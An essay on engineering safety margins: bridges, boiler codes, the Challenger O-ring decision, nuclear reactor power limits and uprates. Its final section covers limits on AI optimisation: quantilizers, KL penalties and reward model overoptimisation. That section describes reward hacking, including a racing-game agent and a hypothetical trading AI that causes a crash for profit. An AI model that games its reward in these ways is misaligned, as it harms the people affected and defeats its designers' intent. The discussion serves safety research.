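The intervals are strikingly regular, but there are only four of them, so coincidence is quite likely. Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*. That is enough to find a collapse near almost any date, so the pattern depends on which ones count as landmarks. The explanation also fits some cases better than others. At Tacoma Narrows, designers had extended a successful type too far. But none of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers had already built. Its designer had assumed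 a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met on the night it fell.

In 1993 Petroski tested the pattern by predicting that a major bridge, probably a cable-stayed one, would fail around 2000. Designers were rapidly lengthening bridges of this type, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck, and the cables had begun to vibrate. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. In 2004 Petroski proposed that footbridges had fulfilled the prediction instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London had swayed so much under pedestrians that the authorities closed them within days of opening. After a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that this "might still be in the range".

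Petroski's forecast is hard to prove wrong if we count a different type of bridge, a sway instead of a collapse, or a date seven years late as fulfilling it. He expects the next test around 2030, but it will mean little unless someone says beforehand what would count as a failure.

The mechanism is more convincing than the timetable. In 1846 a government inspector passed the Dee Bridge, the longest of its kind, although he disliked the design. He all but admitted that he did so because many similar bridges seemed to be standing safely, but those bridges were all shorter and had not shown that one of this length could stand.

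### A reduction with reasons

Some lower factors are better justified. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers first issued its boiler code in 1915, after boiler explosions had killed thousands of people. The code required designers to keep the stress in the metal below one-fifth of its breaking strength, a factor of 5. The society cut this to 4 during the Second World War to save steel, and later made the change permanent. In 1999 it reduced the factor for most ordinary pressure vessels to 3.5. Where the metal's breaking strength determines how thick a vessel's wall must be, the 1999 change makes the wall 12.5% thinner.

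Steel had become tougher and more uniform since 1915, welding had improved, and inspectors could use X-rays and ultrasound to find flaws inside a weld. The code had also gained rules to prevent brittle fracture, in which a cold or flawed vessel cracks suddenly. The society could therefore name dangers that the extra metal had once guarded against and the measures that now addressed them. Designers who do more detailed analysis and inspection under a stricter part of the code may use a factor of 2.4.

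Commercial pressure also played a part, because foreign codes already allowed thinner vessels. The wartime cut in the factor was a gamble. The society justified it afterwards by the lack of trouble, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning at the Dee Bridge. But there are enough boilers and pressure vessels that a rise in failures would be noticed. The committee also knew that it was lowering the factor, and by how much.

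### The joint in the Shuttle's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the Space Shuttle. Each was a stack of steel cylinders packed with propellant. Where two cylinders met, the rim of one fitted into a groove in the other, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. When the motor lit, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap within a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup. The joint at the nozzle also had two rings.

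In 1977 engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The steel held, but the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that the test had also revealed a serious flaw. The pressure bent the joint open by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm), whereas the designers had expected it to close. The case met its safety factor of 1.5, but that factor did not measure whether the O-rings would seal the joint.

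Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected, and in 1979 called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the design. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. Three months later NASA waived its requirement that the joint have a backup.

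Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the worst possible loss was 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing could still seal, and NASA accepted this margin of about 6% as grounds for continuing to fly.

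Meanwhile, a safety check was making the erosion more common. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by pumping in air, and NASA had raised the air pressure so that the putty could not hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas later passed through them to the rubber rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage or leakage rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase, and to 88% after the second.

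In April 1985 the first O-ring in a shuttle booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches, and never sealed. The second ring eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later explained that the limit applied only if the first ring sealed. He placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

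### A safety factor of three

People at NASA described the margin in at least three ways, and the numbers were far apart:

| Argument | Damage a ring could bear | Damage predicted or seen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight reviews, 1984 | 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches, the worst predicted | 1.06 |
| Mulloy's testimony, 1986 | 0.125 inches, from a later test | 0.053 inches, the worst seen between two cylinders | 2.4 |
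| Case for flying after erosion in January 1985 | The ring's full radius | One-third of the radius | 3 |

For the nozzle ring that lost 0.171 inches, the 0.125-inch figure would give a ratio of 0.73.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked the last of these arguments in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing. The booster's designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint.

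Feynman also criticised the formula used to predict erosion. Analysts had fitted a curve to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Given that scatter alone, erosion of twice the predicted 0.090 inches would not have been surprising, and 0.180 inches is more than even the later test showed a ring could withstand.

A damaged structure can still have a safety margin. Aircraft engineers often assume that a structure contains small cracks, calculate how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to catch them in time. Feynman accepted that such a calculation could be sound if the models and materials were well tested. NASA had no comparable understanding of the O-rings, whose erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody had fully worked out.

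He found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule was that a part could fly for half as long as two test samples had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule would have limited the blades to under 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Officials also argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke, so they treated the cracks as a maintenance problem.

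According to Feynman, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles.

### The launch decision

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26 °F (−3 °C) at the launch site the next morning. The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, with the rings at 53 °F (12 °C), and soot had blown past four of them. Thiokol had since tested how quickly the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 100 °F it stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. The second ring could be relied on only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

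Thiokol's engineers recommended that evening against launching below 53 °F. The Presidential Commission heard that George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy also challenged it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not put numbers on his concern when asked to. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75 °F.

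That objection came from looking only at flights with damage, some of which had launched in warm weather and some in cool. With the undamaged flights included, the record showed that heat had damaged rings on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The dividing temperature was chosen after seeing the data, which weakens the result somewhat, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

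Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves for half an hour. A test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it offered some reassurance. But that test measured how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, while the engineers were worried that cold rubber would move too slowly to seal. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation.

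Lund later testified that they had ended up trying to prove the motor would not work, when they usually had to prove that it would. As a result, the lack of data at low temperatures, which would normally have stopped the launch, became an argument for it.

The joints were at about 31 °F (−1 °C) at launch. One in the right-hand booster leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

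### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. They then compared the next damaged ring with the last one instead of with the original design, which allowed no damage, so it looked less alarming. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

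Mulloy's testimony fits her account. He told the Commission that a launch constraint meant checking whether new damage was within NASA's experience. Every damaged ring that came back from a successful flight added to that experience, so the standard loosened as the problem got worse.

The main objection to Vaughan's account is that it spreads the blame so widely that nobody in particular is responsible. Many people who worked on the joint never came to see the damage as normal. Marshall's engineers had objected since the 1970s. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem. On the night before the launch, identifiable managers overruled a written recommendation from their own engineers.

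Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident better than the night before the launch. In an August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters, Thiokol called the lack of a good backup seal critical but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions. But by January 1986 the engineers had recognised that the cold took them outside those conditions, and the managers chose to go ahead.

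In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged the wing of another Shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Foam had hit Shuttles since the first flight. The design did not allow for this, but NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. Vaughan helped the investigation board with its report, so the board's agreement with her is not independent evidence. But most of the managers from 1986 had left by then, so blaming them does not explain why NASA made the same mistake again.

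## Power limits on nuclear reactors

NASA's managers could waive their own limits on the Shuttle's boosters, but the operator of an American nuclear reactor needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the limit on the reactor's heat output, which is set in the plant's licence. The NRC took over in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Much of the argument for a power limit rests on a calculation of what would happen if a large pipe broke. Critics attacked that calculation in the early 1970s, and operators have since found several ways to recover some of the power they lose because of it.

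### Heat after shutdown

A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity produces about 3,000 MW of heat. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. For a reactor that has run for a long time, a common approximation puts this decay heat, t seconds after shutdown, at

0.062 × t^(−0.2) of the earlier power

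One minute after shutdown, the reactor still produces decay heat equal to 2.7% of its earlier power, or 82 MW. This falls to 36 MW after an hour and about 19 MW after a day. Decay heat is proportional to the earlier power, so running the reactor at 10% higher power leaves 10% more heat to remove.

The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside tens of thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) gives typical temperatures at full power of about 4,000°F (2,200°C) at the centre of a pellet and only 600°F (315°C) in the cladding, because water flows past it. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water escapes. The heat stored in the pellets then spreads into the cladding, and radioactive decay adds more. An emergency cooling system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the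 fuel will begin to melt.

Hot zirconium also reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat and makes the cladding brittle, so it may shatter when cold water reaches it, and the pieces could keep water from the rest of the core. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) therefore sets two limits for the cladding in the calculated accident. It may not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation may not use up more than 17% of its thickness at any point.

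The calculation has to start from pessimistic assumptions. The standard assumption in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* is that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case the instruments read low. A plant licensed for 3,000 MW of heat must therefore stay within both limits at 3,060 MW. The original rule, in the Federal Register of January 1974, also added 20% to the decay heat calculated from a proposed industry standard. If the calculated cladding temperature is too high, the operator has to lower the power, change the fuel or improve the cooling.

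### The emergency cooling hearings

In late 1970, engineers at an AEC test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it could cool the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the computer programs had not predicted the loss of water, and the AEC used similar programs to judge real reactors. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that still relied on them, with a temperature limit of 2,300°F (1,260°C). Every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet that limit.

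The best-known challengers were Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ford was an economics graduate in his twenties, and Kendall was an MIT physicist who had never worked on reactors. When the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972, they supplied the technical case for a coalition of about 60 citizens' groups. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* dates from soon after the hearing and clearly takes their side, but much of its evidence comes from the AEC's own staff and laboratories.

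The AEC's calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape. But in experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had swollen, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. The AEC had cancelled the experiments in June 1971. Kendall calculated from the results that about 85% of the rods might help block 70% to 100% of a cooling channel. Oak Ridge's associate director told headquarters that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

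Two AEC officials, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that same month that the programs could not predict the cooling system's performance well enough to serve as a basis for licensing. Colmar testified that reactors should run at reduced power until experiments settled the matter. Norman Lauben, who served on the task force that wrote the interim rules, said that lowering one variable by 20% could turn an acceptable cooling system into one that might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said a 20% difference was within the uncertainty of measurement. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, thought the rules were cautious enough, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

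Lauben's testimony was probably the most damaging, because a margin gives little protection if the measurement error in one input can erase it. The AEC answered that the calculation contained other margins. For example, the calculation probably underestimated how much heat the escaping water would carry away, and so overestimated the fuel's temperature by several hundred degrees. The AEC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said that nobody had shown every part of the analysis to be cautious, but that reactors could run without undue risk. Three of the four manufacturers wanted weaker rules, and the fourth, General Electric, accepted the interim rules.

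Cautious assumptions about heat could make up for a moderate error elsewhere in the calculation, but nobody knew whether they would make up for a blocked core. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations nobody had checked with a full-scale experiment.

The hearing did not consider how likely a pipe was to break. According to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), that question was outside the hearing's scope because the rules assumed the accident had occurred. The hearing therefore produced a maximum temperature but no estimate of the probability of a meltdown.

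### Where 2,200°F and 17% came from

After 125 days of hearings and more than 22,000 pages of transcript, the AEC issued its final rule on 28 December 1973. The rule lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and added the 17% limit on oxidation. It also required calculations to allow for swelling and bursting of the cladding, which was a partial victory for the critics. When the staff proposed the changes, Kendall had called them largely "cosmetic" because the basic experiments were still missing. The staff had thought some plants might have to cut power by as much as 20% until they improved their cooling systems, though others doubted that any plant would need to.

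Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, traced both limits, 17% oxidation and 2,200°F, mainly to tests at Oak Ridge. Hobson, a researcher there, oxidised cladding tubes in steam, quenched them in water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. At 275°F (135°C), roughly the temperature of the cladding once water had covered it again, a ring lost all ability to bend when the oxide and the brittle layer under it made up about 44% of the wall. The AEC's staff showed that 17% oxidation, calculated with a standard equation, was a somewhat stricter limit than Hobson's. His boundary held only for metal oxidised below 2,200°F.

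Other experiments suggested that the limits could be looser, because tubes that were free to move had survived quenching after worse oxidation. The commissioners found this reassuring but declined to rely on it, because nobody could calculate all the forces on a fuel rod in a real accident. They preferred to keep the metal ductile, which would help whatever the forces turned out to be.

Later tests suggest that the commissioners' reserve was wise, because it covered a force that the simpler tests had left out. When Japanese researchers clamped the tubes at both ends before quenching them, the tubes broke much more easily, although the 17% limit still seemed adequate. In a French experiment with a bundle of rods, one rod broke up at about 16% oxidation, but at around 1,330°C, far above the temperature limit.

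The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the group Friends of the Earth wanted the AEC to shut down or derate twenty plants while it was still deciding. An appeals court ruled against them in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975, reported in Environmental Law Reporter). The court held that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is less than a guarantee. The judges reasoned that if any adverse testimony could force a shutdown, a regulator could hardly reopen its own rules. That is a fair point, but the AEC had given critics reason to doubt that it would act on bad news. Rosen lost his post as head of his branch just as the hearing began, and halfway through it the AEC told its licensing boards to go ahead with seventeen new plants.

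### The fuel that shrank

The AEC did cut power in another case, before the new rule was ready. Inspectors had found that fuel pellets at the Ginna plant in New York State had shrunk under irradiation, an effect called densification. Shrinkage widens the gap between a pellet and its cladding, so heat escapes more slowly and the pellet runs hotter. If the cooling water is lost, more stored heat then spreads into the cladding. Shrinkage also leaves gaps between the ends of pellets, which cause small local peaks in power.

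General Electric told the AEC that the effect would be negligible in its boiling water reactors and need not limit their operation. The AEC's staff made the company model it anyway. The AEC's *Further Operating Limits for Ten Boiling Water Reactors* (1973) includes one fuel supplier's calculations for Oyster Creek. The supplier calculated a peak cladding temperature of 2,230°F under the interim method. With a pessimistic figure for heat flow across the gap in every rod, the temperature rose to 2,618°F, well over the limit then in force.

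On 24 August 1973 the AEC ordered new limits at ten reactors: Oyster Creek, Nine Mile Point, Vermont Yankee, Millstone, Pilgrim, Monticello, Dresden 2 and 3, and Quad Cities 1 and 2. It capped the heat from each foot of fuel instead of ordering a percentage cut in total power, so the loss of output depended on how evenly a plant could spread the heat. *Fuel Densification* (Giambusso, 1973) states that at Monticello in Minnesota, the average across any bundle of rods could not exceed 11.5 kilowatts per foot at any height. The AEC had also lowered the limit for any single rod, normally 17.5 kilowatts per foot, by up to 3.8% to allow for local peaks. The owner had three days to report how much power the plant could still produce.

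When the fuel changed in a way its designers had not expected, the AEC reduced the load on it, which was the reverse of the normalisation of deviance at NASA. But the AEC was not equally strict with every plant. Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973) records that on the same day, judges refused to overturn its decision to let nine plants keep their authorised power while it studied densification further.

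### Three kinds of uprate

An uprate is a permitted rise in a reactor's maximum power. The NRC approved the first on its list, 5.5% at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, in 1977. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* divides them into three categories:

| Kind | Typical rise | Where the power comes from | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | A more accurate reading of the power | Proof of the new meter's accuracy |
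| Stretch | Up to about 7% | Capacity already in the design | Analyses showing that the plant stays within its design limits |
| Extended | Up to about 20% | Major new equipment, such as turbines and generators | A broad review of the whole plant at the higher power |

The NRC has no specific guidance for stretch uprates. Its reviewers refer to earlier approvals and to the December 2003 standard for extended uprates, according to the NRC's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates*. Relying on earlier approvals is reasonable if the plants are alike, but the inspector of the Dee Bridge, which later collapsed, also reasoned from similar structures that were still standing.

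Recapture is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Operators calculate a reactor's heat output largely from the flow of water into the steam system and the heat each kilogram of water picks up, so a 1% error in the flow causes an error of about 1% in the calculated power. Newer meters measure the flow by timing pulses of ultrasound through the water.

Take a plant with a licence for 3,000 MW, whose safety analysis assumes 3,060 MW. If a new meter cuts the error from 2% to 0.4%, the operator can keep the analysis at 3,060 MW and solve for the new licensed power:

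3,060 / 1.004 = 3,048 MW

The gain is 48 MW of heat, or 1.6%, and the calculated accident does not change. In a real case, NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* raised the limit for each reactor by a similar percentage, from 3,951 to 4,016 MW. If the analysed power stayed at 102% of the old limit, the remaining error would be about 0.35%.

In the first example, suppose that 2% and 0.4% are each two standard deviations of measurement error. The chance that the true power is above 3,060 MW is then about 2.3% both before and after the uprate, but the reactor's average power is 48 MW higher after it. If the old 2% margin also covered something besides measurement error, that protection is now smaller.

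The 2% margin may well have been meant to cover more than instrumentation error. The original rule, which NRC (1998) quotes, required an allowance for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", while the current text mentions only instrumentation error. A comment in the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (1999) quotes the agency's finding that the 1974 record contains no documented basis for the 2%. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected in a letter from its chairman (Powers, *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50*, 1999) that nobody was considering the effect of a smaller margin. The NRC adopted the change allowing a smaller margin the next year.

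### The steam dryer at Quad Cities

In December 2001 the NRC approved extended uprates of 17.8% for both reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois. Each has a steam dryer, a large steel assembly at the top of the reactor vessel that removes droplets from the steam before it goes to the turbine. In the summer of 2002, after the second reactor had run at the higher power for only a few months, a cover plate broke off its dryer. The operator repaired it, but in 2003 the dryer cracked again, and the first reactor's dryer failed too. The operator replaced both dryers in 2005.

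Faster steam caused the damage. A 17.8% increase in steam speed raises the ordinary forces of the flow by about 39%, because they grow with the square of the speed. But the faster steam also made short pipes leading to relief valves resonate as it blew across their openings, like a bottle when someone blows across the top. The resulting pressure waves shook the dryers until the metal cracked. The vibration also wore out parts of the relief valves, which protect the reactor from excess pressure.

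The emergency cooling analysis could not have revealed any of this because it dealt with a broken pipe and hot cladding, while the dryer failed with every pipe intact and the fuel within its limits. The dryer had received less scrutiny because it had no safety function, although loose pieces of it could have jammed a valve that had one. The NRC published its standard for reviewing extended uprates two years after approving this one.

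### Better knowledge or a wish for more power

Between 1977 and early 2014 the NRC approved uprates totalling 7,036 MW of electricity, about the output of seven large reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates*. It has approved more since, including the one at Peach Bottom. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Energy to help the industry add another 5,000 MW through uprates by 2030. The reactor designer Westinghouse (2026) now markets "EPU+", a large uprate combined with an overhaul to extend the plant's life.

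The motive for an uprate is weak evidence of whether it is safe, because operators nearly always want the power. Licensees had asked for the recapture rule (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000), and NRC (2000) presented it as a way to allow "small, but cost-beneficial, power uprates", but the new meters really were more accurate.

An outsider can learn more by comparing the safety analyses from before and after a power increase. In a pure recapture, the analysed power stays the same and only a measured error shrinks. If the analysed power rises, or the calculated cladding temperature moves closer to 2,200°F, the operator is using up some of the margin. If the analysis has switched to a less pessimistic method, the outsider should ask which experiment justified the change and whether that experiment was done before the operator applied for more power.

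The NRC (1988) allowed more realistic calculations after years of research on cooling, including experiments. Even then, one commissioner asked whether the agency should bar power increases until it had settled open questions about severe accidents. The research had improved predictions of one type of accident, but operators could use the safety margin it freed to raise the power of the whole plant.

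Regulators who follow the evidence should also sometimes lower a limit. The AEC did so when it found that fuel densified. Much later, researchers discovered new ways that cladding becomes brittle, and the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new limits to account for them. If every discovery at an agency led to more power, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the agency was looking only for discoveries that allowed it.

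Even a perfect meter could recover no more than the 2% allowance, so any larger uprate must draw on something else. American reactors have a total capacity of roughly 97,000 MW of electricity, so recapturing the allowance could supply less than 2,000 MW of the government's 5,000 MW target, even if no plant had already done so. At least 3,000 MW would have to come from spare design capacity, new equipment or new calculations, and a better meter is no evidence that any of those is safe.

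## Mathematical limits on how hard an AI system optimises

AI researchers have looked for a way to cap optimisation, meaning how hard a system searches for the actions that score best, much as a reactor's licence caps its heat output in megawatts. One proposal has a provable bound on harm. Developers mostly use a looser limit, which is easier to apply but guarantees much less.

### How a good score leads to bad actions

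Suppose an AI system trades shares and its owner scores it by profit. Most ways to raise profit are harmless, but one very profitable plan might be to bet on a crash and then cause it. Profit doesn't measure the damage to everyone else, so a system that seeks the highest possible profit has no reason to avoid this plan. A system that seeks only a decent profit will probably never come across it.

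Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an agent that scored highly in a racing game without completing the course. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Even when errors in the score are random, a system that picks the top-scoring answer out of thousands will tend to pick one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

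### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a more cautious way to choose actions, in a paper for a 2016 conference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action at random from what is left.

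Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base, and c(a) for the harm it does, which is zero or more. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q leaves a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to scale up what remains by 1/q. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. (If an action straddles the cut-off, it keeps part of its probability.) The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

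Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most one time in ten thousand. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%.

The quantilizer does not use the harm c(a) to select actions, so the bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. Varshney's safety reserve for machine learning could not provide such a bound, because its designer had to list the possibilities in advance.

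A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker bound. If scores under the base follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base's average | Most that expected harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Going from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the score but allows ten times as much harm. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee against every possible harm achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* restates the guarantee in terms of true value. If everything the score leaves out can only make an action worse, a quantilizer gives the best lower bound on the result's true value.

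Critics of unambitious AI systems often object that a system that aims only for "good enough" might reach its target by building another system that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if the action is very unlikely under its base distribution, because a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. If the base distribution is human behaviour and people would build such a system one time in a billion, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten million.

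Like a safety factor, 1/q is only a ratio, so the risk it allows depends on the risk in the base. If the base causes a disaster one time in a hundred, a q of 0.01 allows a disaster every time.

### Many decisions in a row

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with a separate one-in-a-million risk under the base. The total risk is about one in a thousand. If the agent quantilizes every decision with a q of 0.01, the total can rise about a hundredfold, to about one in ten, which is the same factor as for a single decision.

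The bound gets much worse when a disaster requires several actions together. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a 1% probability under the base. The probability of all three under the base is one in a million. But if each action makes up the entire top 1% by score at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time. Over n steps, a disaster can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base, which here is a million times.

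Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the theory to sequences of decisions in a world with finitely many states. This generalises the easier case in which the harms are independent.

A simple remedy is to rank whole plans instead of single actions. The ratio for a complete plan is then 1/q, however many steps it has. But the agent can no longer make an unusually good choice at every step, because hardly any of the base's plans do.

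*Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies a similar total limit to language models, to stop them reproducing copyrighted text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the method compares its probabilities with those of a second model that it treats as safe. The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios at each token, so their logarithms add up. The method can therefore set one budget for the whole text and carry forward what is left over from easy tokens to later ones. For a 100-token text to stay within a ratio of 100, the average token can be only about 4.7% more likely than under the safe model.

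### Where a trusted base would come from

Taylor suggested using human behaviour. A language model that has only been pretrained roughly approximates this, because it has learned to predict what people write. A developer could have it propose 1,000 actions, score them all, and choose one at random from the best ten.

Developers already do something close to quantilization with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among those n, so its chance of being picked is at most n times its chance of being written in a single try. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with a q of 0.01.

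Training a model to behave like a quantilizer without generating all those candidates is harder, and a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes it as an open problem. Human behaviour is also safer in some situations than in others. A base distribution drawn from ordinary office work gives little evidence of what people would do with abilities no person has had.

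### The penalty used in practice

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then goes through reinforcement learning to raise its predicted score. To stop it drifting too far from its starting point, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

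average score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A KL of zero means that the trained model behaves exactly like the original.

The quantilizer limits the ratio P/Q for every action, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so limiting KL protects much less against rare disasters. Suppose training raises the chance of one disastrous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The KL is only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 has a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, but could raise the same risk to at most one in ten thousand. Its KL is 56 times as large, even though the risk of this disaster is at least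 100 times lower.

### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the classic measurements of how much optimisation is too much. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold reward changed.

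The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. To find the best stopping point, set the slope of the curve to zero:

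dR/dd = α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β

The gain at the peak is α²/4β. At twice that distance, d = α/β, all of it is gone.

For best-of-n sampling KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL (nats) | Answers sampled (n) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
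| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

A developer who samples 22,000 answers instead of six does about 3,700 times as much work for the same quality.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to an n of 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could safely optimise against them for longer.

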